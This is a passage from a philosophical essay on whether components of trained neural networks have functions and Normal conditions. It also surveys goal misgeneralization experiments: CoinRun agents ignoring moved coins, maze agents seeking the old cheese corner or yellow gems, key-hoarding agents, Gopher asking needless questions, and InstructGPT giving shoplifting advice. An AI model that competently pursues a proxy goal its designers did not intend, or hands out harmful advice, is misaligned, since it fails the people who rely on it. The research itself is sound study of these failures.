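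Suppose one more seed lands on fertile soil, well away from any red stones, and doesn't grow. If rain, air and everything else in the explanation of past growth were present, Millikan would conclude that the fault lies in the seed. Garson and Piccinini's verdict depends on how one describes the situation. Described as fertile soil, it resembles all ten successes, but described as fertile soil without red stones, it resembles only two, and one might then conclude that the seed is not at fault because its situation was not typical.

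Defenders of the statistical account can reply that "contributes" is a causal word, so the description of a situation should include only the features that affect the contribution, which leaves out the stones. This seems right. But to apply it, they must already know which features affect the outcome, and a Normal explanation supplies that knowledge. They can therefore match Millikan's verdicts on such cases by using explanations to decide what to count.

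Millikan meets the same problem when she applies Cummins's notion to living things, because she can rely only on frequencies among organisms that reproduce. If nearly all kittens chase their tails, then tail-chasing is as regular a part of the lives of cats that reproduce as eating is. She proposes to view the organism as something like a flow chart, in which the output of each part serves as input to others, and to ignore whatever does not systematically feed back into these parts. She does not specify how regularly a process must occur to count, but points to clear cases and tolerates vagueness about the rest.

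Millikan is less tolerant of thresholds in other people's theories. Larry Wright, another philosopher of function, analysed goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that occurs because it "tends to bring about" the goal. Millikan asks how strong the tendency must be, and says that any answer would be arbitrary. One could similarly ask Garson and Piccinini how many of the successes make a situation typical, and whether the eight in ten near red stones would be enough. But it would be just as fair to ask Millikan how many successes make up the bulk. The vagueness has a smaller role in her theory, though. It affects which past successes an explanation has to cover, but once that is settled, a condition is either needed for the deduction or not.

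### Past versus present

The tense matters when circumstances change. Grey squirrels flee in a zigzag, which Millikan calls a very good strategy against a heavier predator and a bad one against a car. As long as some squirrels still escape predators this way, both accounts agree that zigzagging is suited to pursuit by a heavier animal, even if cars are now the more frequent danger. In a town with many cars and no predators, zigzagging no longer contributes to survival. On Garson and Piccinini's account, with the town's squirrels as the population, it therefore has no function and there are no situations appropriate for it. On Millikan's account, its function is still to escape predators, but a Normal condition is missing.

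Millikan does not insist that past selection fixes a trait's function forever. In *Biofunctions* she discusses traits that no longer have the effect selection once favoured. She finds it sensible to count, as Peter Schwartz suggests, only effects that selection favoured *and* that the trait still sometimes produces. But she also thinks one may say that a trait has a function it seldom or never performs any more, and she prefers to treat the baby's reflex this way. If a trait has taken on a new use, she expects that selection has recently been preserving it for that use, so its history soon matches its present role. In a population that has lived the same way for a long time, past and present successes depend on the same conditions. The two accounts diverge most just after a change, before selection has had time to act.

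Some philosophers regard the reference to the past as a defect. The blog post *Teleological Functions* defends an account on which functions are contributions to an organism's goals. It counts leaving out selection history as an advantage, because that history is typically unknown and may be unknowable, especially to neuroscientists. Statistical accounts that consider only present contributions share this advantage. Anyone can count the seeds growing now and see what they are growing in, but the seeds that explain why this plant exists rotted or sprouted long ago.

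Millikan replies that this confuses evidence for a function with what the function consists in. Litmus paper turning red is good evidence of acidity, but acidity isn't the power to redden paper. Similarly, what a trait does now is good evidence of what it did in the past, and she thinks that in the actual world this evidence is practically infallible. How often a condition accompanies present successes can likewise be evidence that it is Normal. This evidence is less reliable just after the surroundings change, when present successes may no longer resemble the ones that explain why the trait is there. During that period, it is necessary to consult the history itself, if a record exists.

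## Can a component of a trained network have Normal conditions?

Training can leave a much better record than biologists have of the heart's evolution. Developers can save a network's parameters at regular intervals, along with the examples it was trained on at each step and its loss, which measures how badly it did on them. But only an item with a function has Normal conditions, so this record can help identify a component's Normal conditions only if training is the kind of history that gives components functions.

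On the main branch of Millikan's definition, that means a history of copying in which earlier items performed the function and later ones exist partly because they did. Her 1984 version, which Christie and colleagues quote, is more exact about the contrast with competitors. It requires the character that the copied items share, *C*, to have correlated with the function, *F*, over a set that included the ancestors and "other things not having C".

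In a network, *C* might be a pattern of weights that makes one part respond to coins, and *F* might be bringing the agent to the coin. Training clearly favours useful effects, but it is less clear that anything in a network is a copy of anything else, or that there are things without *C* to compare with those that have it.

### How gradient descent changes a network

Most neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent. In the basic version, one step is

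*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> − *η* ∇*L*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of all the network's parameters after *t* steps, and *L* is the loss averaged over the training distribution. The gradient ∇*L* has one entry for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The minus sign makes each parameter move in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate *η*, a small positive number, sets the size of the step. If *η* is 0.01, a weight with a gradient of 3 falls by 0.03 and a weight with a gradient of −0.5 rises by 0.005, so each weight changes in proportion to its effect on the loss.

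Computing the average over all the data at every step would take too long, so programmers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples. For an agent like the one in CoinRun, the algorithm instead estimates the gradient of the expected reward and moves the parameters to increase that reward.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe the process with an invented credit-scoring network called SmartCredit. It has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. Its designers train it on millions of old cases that human assessors have already scored. After each case, the program works out whether small changes to the weights would have brought the network's output closer to the assessor's score, and if so, makes them. The program overwrites the old weights with the new ones, so there is only ever one network, and no version of it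 has offspring.

### Selection with a population of one

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is nevertheless a form of artificial selection. They ask whether large language models have internal states that represent the world, which on theories like Millikan's depends on functions. They argue that just as natural selection tends to preserve traits that raise fitness, training tends to preserve configurations of weights that reduce prediction error. They conclude that a configuration's function depends on how it helped to reduce that error, much as a trait's function depends on what natural selection favoured it for.

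They acknowledge the crucial difference that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in the direction of lower loss. They doubt that this matters to theories of function, since in both cases an optimization process gives a clear sense of the goal and of what would count as going wrong.

If the point of a function is to explain why something is there, a component of a trained network seems to have one. A component that gradient descent built up because it lowered the loss is there because of that effect, whether or not the changes that produced it were random. But Millikan also requires that ancestors *actually performed* the function. The gradient measures what a small change would do before the network undergoes it, so a component first begins to form because of an effect that it would have but that no earlier version of it has had.

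This problem is less serious for a component that has been at work for some time. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. For a single parameter *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>, the change in one step is then

−*η* (∂*L*/∂*θ*<sub>*i*</sub> + *λθ*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *λ* sets the strength of the decay. A parameter with no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so it shrinks towards zero. A parameter can stay large only if the loss would rise as it shrank, in which case the gradient pushes it back up. The program calculates that gradient from what the network, with the component in it, actually did on the latest examples. An established component therefore persists because of its effects, and each version of it is nearly identical to the one before. If that counts as copying, the component has ancestors that performed its function.

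Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection doesn't need a population. This matters for a single network, which may seem to leave nothing for selection to choose between. He requires only that a system's features vary randomly, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the recent ones did. His model is a single lock, which never reproduces, with 23 wheels that each show one of 26 letters. Somebody spins the wheels to try to spell a target phrase. At one attempt per second, this would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years if they spun every wheel each time, but about ten minutes if each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter.

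Arthur includes neural networks among the systems he discusses, but his account fits gradient descent imperfectly. The starting weights and the choice of batches are random, but the direction of each step mostly isn't. Weights can also persist without helping the network, because where the loss is high but nearly flat, the gradient is close to zero and the weights hardly change. A component's survival alone is therefore weak evidence that it has a function.

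Millikan's definition also requires a contrast with things that lack *C*. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) finds this contrast in the variation among the network's random starting weights. A large network begins with many more patterns of weights than it needs, and gradient descent strengthens the ones that reduce the error and weakens the rest. Another possible contrast is with earlier stages of the same network. Before the coin-detecting pattern formed, the network lacked it and reached fewer coins. Those earlier stages were actual things without *C*, as the definition requires, though Millikan hardly had successive stages of one object in mind.

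### Retention without copying

A broader theory of function would not require us to count a slightly altered network as a copy. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, defines a trait's function as an activity that caused its differential reproduction or its differential retention within a population. A trait can therefore have a function if it lasted longer than some alternative because of what it did. His main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. Synapses do not reproduce, but the brain keeps some and loses others, partly because of their activity.

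Garson argues that the reasons for accepting the older theory also support his. Philosophers value the older theory because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there, and allows a trait to have a function it cannot perform. A theory based on differential retention does all this too, so he considers the restriction to copies arbitrary.

Millikan and Garson describe learning from reward differently. Millikan thinks that when an animal repeats a rewarded action, it copies the earlier action, so trial and error can create new functions. Garson finds it more natural to think of one disposition outlasting others. In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau consider the proposal that learning from reward and the brain changes underlying it are both selection processes. Reinforcement learning also strengthens dispositions that led to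 reward, so on either description, the CoinRun agent's disposition to run and jump to the right has a history much like that of a rat's disposition to press a lever.

Garson intends his theory for biological functions and doesn't count it as a defect if the theory fails to cover artefacts, so applying it to networks goes beyond his claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* likewise refers to natural selection or "some other natural process of selection", and training may not count as natural because people run it on purpose. But this doesn't seem to rule training out. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, accepts that some selection processes involve minds, as when animals choose their mates. He insists only that the resulting function doesn't depend on what anyone now thinks or wants. Once training is over, its effects on a component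 don't depend on anyone's opinion either.

A more serious objection is that retention is too common to be enough for a function. Garson discusses an example from Kingsbury, in which the soft rocks on a beach wear away and the hard ones remain because they are hard. Nobody would say that their hardness has a function. Garson's theory requires a population, which he defines as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. If each rock wears away regardless of the others, the rocks are not a population in this sense.

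Unlike the rocks, components of a network compete, because they affect one another's chances. Suppose two components contribute *a* and *b* to an output that should be 10, and the loss is ½(10 − *a* − *b*)². Gradient descent pushes each contribution upward with a strength of 10 − *a* − *b*. At the start, when both are zero, each gets a push of 10. But if *a* has already reached 9, the push on *b* is only 1, because the first component has corrected most of the error.

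It is still unclear where such a population begins and ends. Every weight can affect the gradients of many others, so the whole network might count as one population. Its members also depend on one another to do anything useful. Roloff raises a similar doubt about learning in animals. He thinks the hardest part of establishing a function by retention may be showing that selection acts within a "delineated population".

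### Functions derived from the training procedure

A component could also derive its function from its producer, without any competition inside the network. Roloff emphasizes that an item with a derived function needs no rounds of selection of its own, provided that its producer already has a function.

Gradient descent is a good candidate for such a producer. Programmers have copied it from project to project because it has repeatedly produced networks with low losses. It therefore plausibly has a relational proper function of its own, which is to produce parameters that give a low loss for whatever loss function and data it receives. Cappelen and Dever point out that SmartCredit's starting program could have learned to evaluate political affiliation or predict people's favourite films given different training data. In Millikan's terms, the data and the loss function are the adaptor, like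 the surface under the chameleon.

This route avoids the problem about a component's first appearance, because the procedure already has its function before training starts. But it supplies only very general functions. Every component comes from a procedure whose function is to lower the loss, so every component would have the function of helping to lower it, including an idle leftover of the random starting weights. To say that one component has the function of detecting coins, we must also know how that component helped lower the loss. Retention is more discriminating here, since it gives the idle leftover no function.

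Functions can also come from designers' purposes. A bank wants SmartCredit to assess creditworthiness, and the network can have that function in the way a hammer has the function of driving nails, though what its designers want may differ from what training rewarded. Cappelen and Dever propose a teleofunctionalist hypothesis, which uses function to explain how an output comes to ascribe a property to something. They also consider what kinds of teleology an AI system can have, but they are mainly interested in what its outputs mean. A purpose for the whole system does not by itself give each of its parts a purpose.

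Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is sceptical of such extensions. He argues that theories which explain representation by function assume a system already organized to use representations, so they can't explain how any system first came to have them. He thinks large language models have not clearly made that transition. If he is right, Goldstein and Levinstein have not shown that training produces representations in his demanding sense. But hearts have functions and Normal conditions without representing anything, and a component of a network might too.

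### Finding the parts

A heart is fairly easy to tell apart from the organs around it, but a component of a network may not be. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie, a customer whose mortgage application has failed, points to the output of one neuron in SmartCredit, the number 13,483, and asks what it contributes. The bank replies that no single neuron means anything and that only the whole network assesses her. If every part of a network contributed a little to everything, there would be no distinct component that could have a function.

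The bank is wrong about at least one network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate classifier could identify from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the activity to change the state of a square, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. So part of its activity did a specific job, even though nobody designed it to.

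Editing matters here because a classifier could succeed by reading information that the network doesn't use. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that a system could use and information that it does use. A rat's brain might carry easily read details of the texture of a maze's walls that make no difference to how the rat finds food. If the information a state carries is unused, it cannot be the reason the state was kept. Editing shows that a component has an effect now, which is good but not conclusive evidence that training kept it for that effect.

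The answer also depends on how the component is chosen. A direction in a network's activity may combine many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to many directions, so two researchers can divide the same network differently. This need not make functions arbitrary, since a hand and one of its fingers each have their own functions. Whoever attributes a function to a component should specify the weights or activity that make it up and show that the component affected the loss during training.

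### The same weights without the training

If a random number generator happened to print the CoinRun agent's exact weights, a network with those weights would play the game just as the trained agent does, including running past a displaced coin. None of its components would have a function on Millikan's account or on Garson's, because they would have no history of selection or retention. This network is the counterpart of Millikan's accidental double of a living person.

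Garson accepts this kind of result and compares having a function to being an igneous rock or someone's sibling. An exact replica of your sister would not be your sister.

Ordinary copies of a trained network, by contrast, belong to a lineage in the straightforward sense that Millikan requires. When a company puts the same file on a thousand servers, each copy has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of its training. An engineer who typed in the same numbers to build a game-playing agent would also give the network a function, derived from the engineer's purpose.

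The accidental network is practically impossible. If each of SmartCredit's 150,000 weights took up 16 bits, the chance of printing them all correctly in one attempt would be about one in 10<sup>722,000</sup>. The thought experiment still shows that someone who knows the weights and can work out everything they do wouldn't make better predictions by also knowing the network's history. Researchers can't work that out for a large network, but its history can suggest what its components rely on.

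### A component that usually does harm

Because gradient descent responds to average loss, training can preserve a component that makes the network slightly worse on almost every input. Suppose a component in a credit-scoring network responds to a pattern of newly opened accounts. On the one per cent of applications with this pattern, it corrects a serious error and lowers the loss by 2.0. On the rest, it adds a little noise and raises the loss by 0.01.

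| Applications | Share | Effect on the loss | Share × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pattern | 0.01 | −2.0 | −0.0200 |
| Without it | 0.99 | +0.01 | +0.0099 |
| All | 1 | | −0.0101 |

The component lowers the mean loss by 0.0101. Let *s* be its strength, and suppose that each of its effects is proportional to *s* and that the table gives their values at *s* = 1. Then ∂*L*/∂*s* = −0.0101, and gradient descent strengthens the component by 0.0101*η* per step on average. If each step used a single application, about 99 steps in every hundred would weaken the component, but the remaining step would strengthen it 200 times as much as any of the others weakened it, more than offsetting them all.

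The one per cent therefore explains why training kept the component. Its typical effect is slightly harmful, so an account based on that effect would miss its function. The baby's hibernation reflex is similar, except that it is usually idle. One could also identify the component's function using Garson and Piccinini's theory, which takes into account the situations in which a trait contributes.

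The Normal conditions come from an explanation of how the component lowered the loss on those rare applications. Two conditions would have to hold. The pattern of accounts would have to be present, and it would have to go with low scores from the human assessors. If customers later began to open accounts in the same way for harmless reasons, the component would respond as before, but the second condition would no longer hold.

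The two effects cancel when the share *p* of applications with the pattern satisfies 2.0*p* = 0.01(1 − *p*), which gives about half a per cent. Below that share, the component raises the mean loss. Some training procedures also limit how far one batch can move the weights. If such a limit reduced the effective benefit on each rare application from 2.0 to 0.5, training would weaken the component overall, because 0.01 × 0.5 is less than 0.0099.

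*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It describes gradient descent as balancing the competing pressures of many examples, and argues that spare parameters help it reach solutions that fit most of the data better. A network with spare parameters might learn to switch the component off on the other 99 per cent of applications. It would then keep the benefit of 2.0 without the harm of 0.01, and the harmful component would have been only an intermediate stage of training.

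The example also treats the component's effect as independent of the rest of the network. Suppose two components each respond to the pattern, and either could correct the error alone. Removing just one would not affect the error, but removing both would raise the loss on those applications by 2.0. Someone who tested the components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Effects also change during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network first memorized the training examples, so it got all of them right but did badly on new ones. Later it learned a general method that worked on both, and then its memorizing components disappeared. Those components had lowered the loss until the general method made them unnecessary. A component that survives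 to the end of training could similarly have started with one job and ended with another.

Reinforcement learning complicates matters further, because the agent's behaviour affects which situations it meets. A component that gets the agent out of pits becomes much less useful once other components have learned to jump over them. Christie and colleagues give a parallel case in which stripes protect zebras from biting flies only while striped animals are rare, because the flies evolve to prefer whatever pattern is common. They object that "stripes reduce bites" would then be a misleading explanation of why zebras are striped. Likewise, "it gets the agent out of pits" would be a poor explanation of the component unless it also specified when in training the agent was still falling into them.

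### Tracing a component's history

A final network cannot reveal all this by itself, but saved parameters from earlier in training might. Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much particular training examples contributed to what a network does. One approach follows directly from the update rule. Let ℓ(*θ*, *z*) be the loss on a single example *z*, and let ∇<sub>*c*</sub> be the part of the gradient that belongs to the parameters of component *c*. If step *t* uses only *z*, those parameters change by

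−*η* ∇<sub>*c*</sub>ℓ(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *z*).

As long as the step is small, this changes the loss on any other input *x* by approximately

−*η* ∇<sub>*c*</sub>ℓ(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *x*) · ∇<sub>*c*</sub>ℓ(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *z*).

The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The sum is positive when the change that lowers the loss on *z* also lowers it on *x*. An investigator can add these estimates over all the steps that used *z* to estimate how much training on *z* improved the network's performance on *x* through this component. In the credit-scoring example, training on applications with the pattern should turn out to have strengthened the component, and training on the others to have slightly weakened it.

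The estimate ignores the curvature of the loss, so it becomes less accurate as the steps get larger. It also omits the indirect effects of a change, such as its influence on how other components develop later. The calculation would have to be adapted for the many training algorithms that use more elaborate update rules than the one above. Developers of large networks rarely save the parameters after every step, so an investigator would usually have to estimate the whole sum from a few saved versions.

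Even a perfect attribution would identify only the examples that built the component, which are the successes that a Normal explanation has to cover. It would not show which features of those examples mattered. If every application with the telltale pattern of accounts also came from the same branch of the bank, somebody would have to change the branch, keep the accounts the same, and check whether the component still responded.

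## What do the experiments show about behaviour and about the components inside?

In most experiments on goal misgeneralization, researchers train an agent, change something in its surroundings and watch what it does. Only a few researchers have also looked for the parts of the network responsible for that behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The main ones use Procgen, a collection of video games in which a program generates each level. Their agents typically trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, then played altered levels without further training. The number of levels matters because an agent trained on only a few tends to memorize sequences of moves and fails altogether when something changes.

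Each network had shared visual layers that fed two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor chose the next move, and the critic estimated the remaining reward. During training, the algorithm used the critic's estimates to evaluate the actor's choices.

### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

In CoinRun, touching the coin brought a reward of 10 and ended the level. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of levels, to find out how much variety in the coin's position would prevent misgeneralization. They counted capability failures on levels like those in training. They also tested the agents on levels with randomly placed coins and counted cases of goal misgeneralization, in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end.

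Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, or about 2,000 of them, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so in a larger share of levels reduced it further.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. Langosco and colleagues therefore measured, as a baseline, how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with every coin at the end hit visible coins more often than this.

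Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50 per cent. With so many levels, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it would have run into more coins even if it ignored them. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

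*CoinRun* promotes a company's own remedy, but its finding about the ordinary agent agrees with a replication by Shah and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. We therefore can't identify an agent's goal from the number of coins it collects alone, since running to the right is enough to collect more than half of them on these levels.

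Shah and colleagues also varied where the coin could be in training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later reached coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one.

Variety of this kind was less effective in a maze game, where the agent is a mouse and only cheese brings a reward. Langosco and colleagues first trained the mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did with cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they still favoured the corner until the region was quite large.

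In a second maze task, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not learn to go to a fixed position. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding mazes in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the reward in training did not distinguish the two.

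The remaining game has keys and chests. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. Collecting keys was never perfectly correlated with reward, unlike the position of the coin in CoinRun. It was a useful step towards the reward, and it happened more often than the reward itself.

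In all four tasks the agents still navigated competently, apart from occasionally getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues also applied their definition to a 20-by-20 grid to test the difference between misgeneralization and incapacity numerically. They wrote rules to generate four types of path and calculated how probable each would be for a goal-directed agent and for a device without a goal. In the table, a smaller −log *p* means a more probable path.

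| Type of path | −log *p*<sub>agt</sub> | −log *p*<sub>dev</sub> | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the goal's old place after it has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classifies the misgeneralizing path as goal-directed and the random path as not goal-directed. But these paths came from rules designed to illustrate the categories, not from trained networks. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for the video games the claim that an agent pursued a goal depends on observers' descriptions and simpler counts.

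### A bad guide, useless shields and a needless question

Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to produce misgeneralization. The sphere-following agent is an exception, because another team had built it to study how agents learn from one another. In training, its expert partner disappeared at random moments, so the agent had to remember the order of the spheres. Nothing directly rewarded it for following its partner, although a separate part of the training objective trained it to predict its partner's position.

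In the test, the partner stayed throughout. Shah and colleagues paired the agent with several kinds of partner, each in 100 randomly generated worlds with five spheres. With the partner that chose wrong spheres, the agent scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. When the agent got stuck with its view upside down, this capability failure therefore reduced its reward much less than skilful pursuit of the wrong goal did.

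In another of their environments, the shift happened without anyone altering the environment. An agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it, but a shield destroys the monster. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In a test of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps did not do this. In the short episodes, the agent sometimes got points for apples and never for shields, which was evidence against the wrong goal, but too little to correct it.

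In a related case, an agent that never stops learning got better at chopping down trees before it had learned to leave enough to grow back. It cleared nearly the whole forest, and learned to cut sustainably only long afterwards.

Shah and colleagues' clearest language-model case uses Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3, by asking for the value of each unknown before answering. They then tested it on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. Gopher usually asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but when there were none it tended to ask anyway. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was, and after the user replied "6" it correctly answered 8. Shah and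 colleagues count this as a failure of goal rather than capability because Gopher could still do the arithmetic and ask questions.

Gopher's parameters did not change during this experiment. The ten examples were part of its input, so they can't have built or preserved any component. Whatever produced the needless question came from Gopher's earlier training on text.

Shah and colleagues are less sure about their InstructGPT example. OpenAI had trained this language model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a shop. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions alone. But the people rating its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, and if they rewarded answers like this one, the advice isn't goal misgeneralization.

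The evidence for all these cases is behavioural.

### Colour channels and the order of training

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, used over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze to examine whether the original maze agent chose the yellow gem because networks learn colours more easily than shapes. They noticed that in the original experiment, shrinking the picture to the network's input size made lines vanish about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to correct this flaw, and the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

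Their explanation starts from how a network receives a picture, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. Suppose it uses the green grid and has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem on a black background. The red line doesn't appear in that grid, so the agent goes to the gem. If the choice is between the gem and a green line, both appear in the grid and the shape can make the difference. The same agent would seem to choose by colour in the first test and by shape in the second.

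The results fit this explanation fairly well. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem. When they offered a red line and a green line on black backgrounds, the agents with a clear preference split about evenly. The agents' preference between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected.

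Ramanauskas and Şimşek also checked the agents' capability. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. Agents could thus have different preferences but equal skill, even though training runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the training levels. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred from an agent's choices which colour grid it used, without examining its network.

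Varying the training environment at random, a standard method called domain randomization, doesn't necessarily prevent goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it still occurred in generated grid worlds. Agents misgeneralized less when the training method selected environments by how far the agent fell short of the best possible result.

In a more recent study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict from an agent's training which goal it will pursue. They trained maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in the mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

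They first analysed 108 agents that had never seen two objects together in training. To see whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object *X* a score *s*<sub>*X*</sub> and modelled the probability of choosing *A* over *B* as

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>*A*</sub> − *s*<sub>*B*</sub>)</sup>).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly orderly preferences, although their training had never required them to choose.

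Shape influenced these preferences more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found. The two experiments used different objects and images, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason not to expect a general rule about colour and shape.

Training history also mattered, because agents still valued features of the first object after training on the second. If both objects were red, for instance, the second stage strengthened the preference for red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the stages could therefore change the final preferences significantly.

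The 2022 experiments mostly focused on what the training environment left ambiguous. Brown and Young's results show that an earlier stage of training can affect how an agent resolves such an ambiguity. Their agents are much simpler than large language models, but they chose the topic partly because developers train those models in several stages, and they cite reports of the models behaving unexpectedly after further training.

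Brown and Young can predict many of the preferences with a model in which a few hidden variables change during training. These variables summarize behaviour and need not correspond to any unit or circuit in the network.

### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' mouse agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese had been somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze.

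They first tested behaviour, using about 5,200 mazes in which the cheese was outside that region and the path forked, with one branch going to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so it didn't simply have the wrong goal. Agents trained with the cheese in a region one or two squares on a side did not pursue distant cheese at all.

Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance is surprising, because a mouse that has to walk around walls gains nothing from it being short. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese helps activate the mouse's pursuit of it, though they are less confident that this distance plays a causal role than that the number of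 steps does.

Mini and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network involved. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, which are the numbers the network computes from the current picture. Positions in the grid correspond roughly to positions in the maze. They picked out, by visual inspection, eleven channels that were active where the cheese was.

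To test whether these eleven channels affect what the mouse does, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention, which sets part of a system to the value it would have had with a different input. If the channels affect behaviour only by indicating where the cheese is, using activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change what the mouse does.

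Across 200 mazes, substituting activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the mouse's most probable move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The channels thus influence behaviour largely, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

Another test gave weaker support. Mini and colleagues compared the eleven channels with other channels chosen at random by measuring the average change in move probabilities over all the open squares in 30 mazes.

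| Activations replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

A different cheese location increases the effect only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts, but the increase is modest. Mini and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the same average could result from many small changes or a few important ones.

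They could also direct the mouse by hand. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value often made it go to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the shortest path to a target square and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along it:

*P*<sub>path</sub> = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*t*</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup>.

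Taking the root prevents long paths from scoring lower just because they are long. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese.

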